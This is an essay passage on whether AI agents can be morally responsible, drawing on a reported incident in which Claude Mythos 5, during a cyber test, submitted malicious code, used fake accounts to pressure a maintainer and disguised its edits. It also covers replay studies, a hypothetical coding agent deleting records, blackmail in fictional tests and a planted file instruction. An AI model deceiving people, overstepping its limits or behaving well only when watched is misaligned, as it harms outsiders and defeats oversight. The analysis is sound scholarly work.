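The best evidence about this comes from an accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well agents could break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

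In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

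AISI thinks Mythos 5 did this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the right instructions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI. They took the summary of its work that Mythos 5 would have had just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information to it, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. The additions suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

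After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the additions didn't change how often it attacked, and even with all 16 it attacked in every replay. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it outright not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

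These replays suggest that Mythos 5 could have the causal control that List requires for free will without the control that Pettit requires for responsibility. List's condition requires, among other things, that an agent with the same goal would act the same way in similar circumstances, and Mythos 5 kept attacking when the details changed. Pettit requires that an agent be able to act on its judgment of which option is better, and here the judgment seemed to have no effect.

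### Why the model attacked anyway

Mythos 5 may have judged correctly but been unable to act on its judgment, but the mismatch between its answers and its actions isn't enough to show this. A thief who admits that stealing hurts people is no less to blame for knowing it, and we would not conclude that he was unable to stop. Whether an agent has control depends on what would change its behaviour.

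Information about harm did not change what Mythos 5 did, but an order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. So it was able to stop, but it responded much more to orders than to the fact that someone would get hurt. A four-year-old might similarly stop pushing another child when her father tells her to, but not when the other child cries. This comparison suggests that Mythos 5 had too little ability to act on its judgment to be a proper target of blame, although it is hard to say how much would be enough.

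It is also doubtful that Mythos 5 was making the judgment when it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the written reasoning of models that went ahead with an attack, and found explicit thoughts about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs, depending on the model. In many runs, the model attacked without having considered real-world harm in writing, and the right answer to the direct question came from a separate run. This looks less like weakness of will than like failing to think about something one knows.

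Another explanation is that Mythos 5 believed it was attacking a character in a test. During the original incident, it called the people it was targeting "personas". Such a false belief can be a good excuse. In the incidents Anthropic described in September, an evaluation company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. An actor who fires a gun after the props manager has told him it is empty has a similar excuse.

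Mythos 5's excuse is worse, because it used bad inferences to reach the belief that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the belief that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours finishing tasks causes it, but their evidence for that cause is indirect.

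An actor who talks himself into thinking the gun is empty because he wants to finish the scene is to blame for what happens, because he could have been more honest with himself. It is not clear that Mythos 5 could have been. The replays are also harder to interpret because they really were simulations, so a model that suspected this would have been right, even if its reasons were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it suspected a simulation too often for its results to be very informative.

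A third possibility is that Mythos 5 had no stable judgment about the maintainer for its actions to follow or ignore. As the task went on, its answers became less accurate and more often described the maintainer as simulated, which the evidence did not support. The results also depended on the exact question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three of the models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. In a broader test, models often treated the same online services as real in one part of a run and simulated in another. This fits Keshet's suspicion that a model's moral statements are specific to the conversation in which it produces them.

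This explanation seems to fit the replays best, at least for Mythos 5, and it also accounts for why false beliefs appeared where they were convenient. Mythos 5 did have a stable goal, since it kept pursuing the task through every change of detail. This is evidence for List's claim that goals can be indispensable to explaining an agent. But its judgments about people were unstable, which counts against the view that it was fit to be held responsible.

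This evidence is limited to cybersecurity exercises, and much of it consists of what models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. It also applies to some models more than others. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, whereas the two Opus models mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or out of bounds.

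That is closer to what one would expect of an agent that acts on its judgment. However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. A person who behaves well only when she thinks someone is watching has control over her behaviour, but her behaviour isn't good evidence that she cares about others.

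### What each verdict means for gaps

If Keshet is right that nothing means anything to a language model, the coding agent did not choose to delete the records in any sense that matters. Himmelreich's definition, which requires at least a minimal agent, then rules out a responsibility gap. Matthias's argument is unaffected because it does not depend on the machine's choices. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. That is plausible for answerability and liability, but if all of them took proper care, none is culpable and the loss was an accident.

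Suppose instead that List is right about choice, and that the coding agent resembles Mythos 5 in having steady goals and unsteady moral judgment. It would be a minimal agent that can choose but can't fairly be blamed. This case gives the most support to the idea of responsibility gaps. The agent's part in the loss goes beyond a burst pipe's, yet there is nobody to blame if the developer, the managers and the engineer were all careful. But meeting List's conditions doesn't guarantee a gap, since a well-kept guard dog that bites someone may meet them without creating one.

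Even if this verdict is right, the AISI incident probably left no responsibility gap. AISI chose to connect the agents to the internet, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models became more capable. Anyone looking for a culprit would have had people to question, and the attack failed anyway.

If an agent's choices were its own, and it could also judge its options and reliably act on that judgment, it would be fit to be held responsible. It could then bear blame that no person deserved, which would close a culpability gap. To test whether an agent acts on its judgment, a developer would have to change what it knows about the harm an action would cause, keep its orders the same and see whether it stops. Asking it whether deleting a customer's only records is wrong wouldn't be enough, because Mythos 5 would probably have given the right answer.

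## Whether a choice shaped by designers can be the agent's own

The coding agent's developer trained it to finish tasks, and with different training it might have left the records alone. So even if the agent chose to delete them in light of its goals, the choice may not have been its own. Courtenage allows that a machine might act intentionally and know what harm is, but argues that it would still not be responsible, because it is in the same position as a person who has been secretly manipulated.

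### Design as hidden manipulation

Courtenage distinguishes restricting what someone can do from controlling what she can want. Suppose a man who wants his rival to suffer secretly arranges things so that an acquaintance can act towards the rival only in harmful ways. If she steals the rival's savings because she wants to, she is responsible, even though she could not have done anything kind. If he instead tampers with her mind until she can't conceive of doing anything except harm, she is not responsible for what she does, even though nothing outside her stops her from being kind. The philosopher Robert Kane calls planting beliefs and desires in someone "covert nonconstraining control", because the victim does what she wants but someone else has determined what she wants.

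Courtenage thinks that designing a machine is a form of hidden manipulation. People build a machine to achieve their own goal, and they can be sure it will do so only if the design fixes what the machine seeks and how it selects its actions. The machine is no more aware of this than a manipulated person is. List identifies agents by asking whether treating something as an agent helps to explain its behaviour. Courtenage objects that this method can't detect hidden manipulation, since a manipulated person may behave just like a free one.

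On this view, adding a random element would not make the machine free. A person who rolls a die to decide whether to hurt someone is responsible because she chose to act on the result, but a machine's designers made that choice for it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not help either, because it would judge the changes by standards that came from its original design.

The point about rewriting code seems to prove too much, because it also applies to people. A person who reconsiders her values starts from values she already has, and the earliest of them came from her genes and her parents. So Courtenage needs a difference between design and upbringing, and the obvious candidate is that designers, unlike parents, get what they planned.

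That is truer of a face-recognition program than of a language model. The coding agent's developer wanted it to repair obstacles and trained it not to remove them, but it sometimes removed them anyway. Claude's blackmail in fictional dilemmas seems to have come partly from science fiction that nobody wrote to encourage blackmail. A manipulator in Kane's sense gets the conduct he wants, so the developer was not covertly controlling the agent when it deleted the records.

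Courtenage accepts that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its design were weak enough. The example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and let it learn how. Courtenage does not say how weak the design would have to be. A design can also be weak because training fails to produce what the developer wanted. Such a failure shows that the developer has limited control over the model, but it doesn't give the model control over itself.

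### Capacities that engineers put there

Critics of robot responsibility often name something that robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that engineers have built a robot that is conscious, has emotions and reflects critically on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it came to have these capacities.

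The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth, who work in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new life, she fully endorses it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. On his view, autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

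Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot is closer to what happened to Beth than to the way people normally acquire their values. In Mele's terms, a value is "compelled" if the agent can't get rid of it and did not arrange for it to be permanent. A robot may learn a great deal for itself, but to learn at all it needs some objective, such as a reward function to maximise. Its engineers supply that objective and the robot can't discard it, so actions rooted in it are not authentically the robot's own.

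This picture doesn't quite fit language models. Developers use a reward function in training, but the finished model need not compute any reward. We can't simply infer its goals from that function, just as we can't infer a person's goals from the fact that evolution favoured ancestors who had many children. But Hakli and Mäkelä could restate the argument to say that the coding agent can't normally change its own weights to remove the tendencies training left in it.

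A harder problem is that people can't get rid of all their drives either. Nobody chose to dislike pain, and hardly anyone could stop disliking it. If one such drive behind an action were enough to excuse it, few people would be responsible for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on the kind of process that formed the agent, and that engineering is the wrong kind. They support this mainly by the comparison with Beth.

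In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) now defends a principle that excuses people like Beth, whose long-standing values were their own doing until someone suddenly replaced them without consent. The principle applies only if the new values leave the person either unable to resist the act or able to resist it only because of other implanted values. A new robot has no earlier values for anyone to replace, so the principle doesn't excuse it. That doesn't show that the robot is responsible, because Mele leaves room for other excuses.

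Mele also describes "minutelings", human bodies that scientists grow for years without consciousness, supply with the complete psychology of a normal adult, and wake for no more than a minute. He is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for a decision it makes in that minute. A coding agent that starts each task with the same weights and no memory of earlier tasks is in some ways like a minuteling, because it has learned a great deal but has no past of its own.

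### Companies have designers too

If being designed excuses machines from responsibility, it might also excuse companies, since people create companies for a purpose and write their rules. Courtenage thinks companies are not excused, because they have human members. For example, a board whose members have come to care about the environment can rewrite the company's policies, and no founder designed those members. Manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and a company is only partly manipulated because its members have free will. A machine's users and developers can change its design too, but Courtenage points out that they are not parts of the machine, so their free will is not part of its will.

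Hakli and Mäkelä also deny that companies can be responsible. In their view, a company's members create it to serve their own purposes and keep control of everything it does, so the members are responsible. Robots can act without continuous human control, so Hakli and Mäkelä need the separate argument from history for them. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), extends the conclusion to teams of people and machines. It argues that such a team could not be a responsible agent, and that a robot that can't be a moral agent can't share responsibility either. This rules out Storrs-Fox's proposal that mixed groups could fill some responsibility gaps.

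Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, instead revise the theory of manipulation, because they are more confident that companies can be responsible than that any existing theory of manipulation is right. In one of their cases, founders set up a company to make a profit from phones. It can't do this without sometimes buying minerals whose sale funds violence, and its contracts and investments prevent it from quickly becoming another kind of company. The company had no say in its purpose, because it didn't exist when the founders chose it. Collins and de Haan still hold it responsible for buying the minerals, because the founders gave it an end and left it to deliberate about how to pursue that end.

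They conclude that manipulation excuses an agent if it both bypasses the agent's deliberation and determines how the agent acts. They think Beth's brainwashing does both because it is so complete.

This principle doesn't mention human members, so we can try applying it to the coding agent. The developer gave the agent the general goal of finishing tasks but did not decide what it would do about this failing test. The agent could have rewritten the code, asked the engineer or deleted the records. If it weighed these options, its design would not excuse it. But training can shape an agent's methods as well as its goals. If the developer's scoring had repeatedly rewarded deletion, the method would have come from training too, and the agent would have had less left to decide.

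Collins and de Haan also excuse an agent that was manipulated despite taking every precaution one could reasonably expect. They expect much more of companies than of Beth. In another case, an outside administrator takes over a company that has long put its workers' safety first. He makes a committee vote separately on three changes that are dangerous only in combination. The committee approves all three, and workers die. Collins and de Haan think the company should have protected its commitment to safety beforehand by writing it into its constitution.

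An AI model can't guard against the training that first gives it goals, but it may be able to guard against later interference. Suppose a file the agent has to read contains a hidden instruction to delete the records. People could reasonably expect a capable agent to ignore that instruction, much as they expect a bookkeeper to ignore a note from a stranger.

### Four ways to cause a murder

The comparison with manipulation comes from a debate about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if determinism is true. *Manipulation and Moral Standing* explains their opponents' argument that someone could meet the compatibilists' conditions for responsibility while living a life that another person had planned in detail.

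The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues this with four thought experiments in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies says each one starts from compatibilist assumptions and prompts an intuition about responsibility.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain by radio and make him reason selfishly as he decides.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly.
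3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly in childhood, and this made him selfish.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. It follows that he isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else if determinism is true.

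Mele's zygote argument reaches the same conclusion in one step. The goddess Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up able to deliberate and control himself as well as anyone. In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) summarises the argument as holding that Ernie is unfree and that ordinary people in a deterministic world are relevantly similar to him. Kearns concludes that the argument does not threaten compatibilism.

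A language model falls somewhere between Pereboom's second and third cases. Its developer creates it with certain tendencies, but does so by exposing it to examples and rewards. Anyone who excuses the model on these grounds has to explain why the same excuse doesn't apply to everybody else. If it does, nobody is culpable for anything, and AI creates no special responsibility gap.

The argument can also start with ordinary people and move to designed ones. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer imagines that Ernie's parents conceived him in the ordinary way but specifically intended him to perform this act one day. Fischer thinks their intention has nothing to do with whether Ernie is responsible for the act as an adult. If that is right, a developer's intentions can't by themselves deprive a machine of its choices.

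A person might have the same excuse even with no manipulator. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses a version in which Plum grows up among radio signals that a machine sends out at random and that no person designed or controls. The signals change him directly. If he is no more to blame here than when neuroscientists control him, he is excused because something bypassed his ability to think for himself, whether or not anyone meant it to. This would support Hakli and Mäkelä's claim that their argument doesn't need an intentional designer, and would answer the objection that nobody planned the coding agent's tendency to remove obstacles.

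But it is hard to see what training bypasses when a model has no earlier ability to think for itself. The signals disrupt the development of a boy who would otherwise have grown up normally, whereas without training there is no model whose development could be disrupted.

### Owning the way one decides

Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that people become responsible by making the process that produces their actions their own. As Mele explains, this ownership condition has three parts. The agent must see that its choices have effects in the world, regard itself as a fair target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude, and have come to these beliefs in an appropriate way from its own evidence. A child typically meets the condition after years of breaking things, being scolded and learning that the scolding is sometimes justified. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*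 (2021), Fischer still defends a requirement that agents have the right sort of past.

The part about evidence matters most for language models. A developer could train a model to write that it deserves blame for its mistakes, or that it is only a program and deserves none. Neither statement would be much evidence of whether it deserves blame, because the model might write it whatever it had done. A model that kept records of its work over many months and came to expect criticism for particular failures would more plausibly have learned this from evidence.

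Mele doubts that the source of these beliefs matters so much. He imagines Phil, a kind man who thinks, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons secretly give him the opposite belief, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny him credit just because surgeons gave him the belief. Collins and de Haan object that many companies have good financial reasons never to see themselves as fair targets of blame, and that these companies are often the worst offenders. An AI system could likewise escape responsibility because its developer had taught it to disown what it did.

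### Training and upbringing

The usual reply to Hakli and Mäkelä is that parents, schools and genes also make people what they are. Training differs from upbringing in several ways, some more important than others.

Developers usually have more definite intentions than parents do, though a tyrannical father may also have definite plans for his son. Definite intentions affect how much blame the developer deserves, but if Fischer is right about John and Mary, they make little difference to whether the machine is responsible.

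Developers can also be more precise, because they can test a model and retrain it. But Diana arranged one particular act, whereas the coding agent's developer knew only that the agent would sometimes remove obstacles. If a developer could fix in advance which file an agent would delete and when, we would have good reason to treat the agent's deliberation as a formality. A developer who influences only general tendencies leaves more for the agent to decide.

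The ability to revise one's values seems more important than either. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine the same story about a robot. A language model can reconsider its approach during a task, but the change doesn't carry over to the next task unless the model keeps notes or its developer retrains it.

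Taylor Cyr makes this kind of opportunity central to responsibility. On his view, as Collins and de Haan report it, even Beth is very slightly responsible straight after her brainwashing, and she becomes more responsible as she gets more chances to change. Collins and de Haan object that a new company would then bear hardly any responsibility for a disaster on its first day. They prefer to ask how much discretion the agent had when it acted. A coding agent may have considerable discretion but almost no opportunity to change its character.

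A person with decent values may never need to revise them, so what matters is whether she would if she had a good reason. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the attack by Claude Mythos 5, adding evidence that a real person would get hurt did not change how often the model attacked. If an agent's goals are that unresponsive to reasons, it has an excuse, whether the goals came from a developer, a random process or a bad childhood.

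Training may also leave an agent with moral beliefs that it takes on trust. In an example by the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor accepts that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend told her so, without thinking it through. The thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* points out that someone like Eleanor might fail to conclude that eating chicken is wrong. It suggests that AI systems that learn from human feedback may defer to people similarly, which may undermine their autonomy. Anthropic's results fit the comparison fairly well, since examples of good conduct improved Claude's behaviour much more when they included ethical reasoning. But a model that copies people's reasons as well as their verdicts may be deferring to them about both.

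Some philosophers think an agent's history doesn't matter at all. Harry Frankfurt held that if someone wholeheartedly wants to do what she does, and the desire fits with the rest of her mind, it makes no difference how she came to have it. Cyr's *Carving a Life from Legacy* defends this kind of view, partly with stories about sophisticated machines, such as Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man". The view's drawback is that it makes Beth responsible for acting on values that brainwashers gave her.

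We can reject the argument from design without accepting that consequence. Beth lost values she had worked out for herself, whereas a new machine has no earlier values to lose. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows for responsible designed agents, though they would be much harder to build on some theories than on others. This seems right. An agent isn't excused merely because people designed it, but it would be excused if their design left it unable to judge or change its goals.

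### The boiling flask

Another argument starts from control over the act itself. Pettit considers it as an objection to blaming companies, in the article that sets out his conditions for fitness to be held responsible:

1. Whatever a company does, individual people do on its behalf.
2. Those people control what they do.
3. If they control an act, a separate agent can't also control that same act.
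4. So the company does not control anything it does.

Pettit rejects the third step, the claim that one agent's control excludes another's. He compares a company's act to the breaking of a closed flask of boiling water. A particular molecule strikes a weak point in the glass and cracks it. But the temperature of the water is also causally relevant, because at that temperature some molecule is almost certain to strike hard enough. Similarly, a company can control whether someone ships a faulty product, by giving orders and replacing anyone who refuses. The employee who ships it controls whether she is the one to do it, so she and the company can both be to blame.

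The argument does not apply directly to AI systems, because its first step is false for them. When the coding agent deleted the records, no person carried out the deletion on its behalf. A critic would instead have to argue that the developer controlled the deletion through training, or that the engineer controlled it through her instructions.

The flask example might still seem to help if the developer takes the place of the temperature. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, an agent causes serious harm in one of every 100,000 tasks. Over a million independent tasks, the chance of at least one such harm is more than 99.99%. By releasing the agent, the developer makes it almost certain that someone will be harmed, and what the agent does in a particular task determines who.

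But the temperature of the water consists in how its molecules move, so the two are not separate. A company is related to its members in a similar way, whereas a developer is separate from its model and finishes its work before the model acts. Training is more like lighting the burner under the flask. The person who lit the burner and the boiling water both helped to break the glass, and nobody thinks we have to choose between them. So the exclusion argument is even weaker against an AI system than against a company, unless a person directs every step. If the engineer had typed the delete command and the agent had only passed it on, the agent would have had nothing left to control.

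Pettit's comparison with boiling water fits better inside the machine, where the numbers behind the delete command and the goal of passing the test are two levels of description of one process. But this doesn't establish that the agent had the control that responsibility requires, since boiling water can also be described at two levels and has no control over anything. Pettit thinks a company has control because it can respond to reasons in directing what its members do, and an AI system would also have to be able to respond to reasons.

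### When nobody meant to manipulate

If design excuses a machine as manipulation excuses a person, we would expect to blame the designer as we would the manipulator. When the dean has Beth brainwashed and she neglects her family for her work, the neglect is largely his fault. Courtenage leaves open who is responsible when a machine is not, but whether a developer is responsible depends on what it intended or could have foreseen.

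If the developer had secretly trained the coding agent to destroy the accounts of a competitor's customers, the developer would be fully culpable and there would be no gap. If the developer had instead rewarded speed alone and ignored trials in which the agent deleted people's files, it would have been negligent, though it would not have intended the loss, and there would probably still be no gap. In the case as described, the developer trained the agent against removing obstacles and warned its buyers. If these precautions were adequate, the developer neither manipulated the agent nor acted negligently.

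The manipulation argument does not easily show that machines create responsibility gaps. A machine's excuse is strongest when a designer has deliberately controlled what it wants, but then the designer is to blame. A gap is more likely when no designer intended or could have foreseen the conduct, but then the machine is less like a victim of manipulation. It would need a different excuse, such as being unable to judge right from wrong or to act on that judgment.

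The case of the random radio signals is the only kind of manipulation case that might leave a responsibility gap. Plum deliberates, kills someone for selfish reasons and has an excuse, and there are no neuroscientists to blame in his place. Himmelreich's definition could cover this if the signals left Plum able to act but not fit to be held responsible, since a minimal agent does not need to have chosen its own values. Calling the killing an accident would be strange, because Plum meant to do it. But someone who learned about the signals might well stop looking for someone to blame, and treat the death much as we treat one caused by a person whose brain tumour had changed his character.
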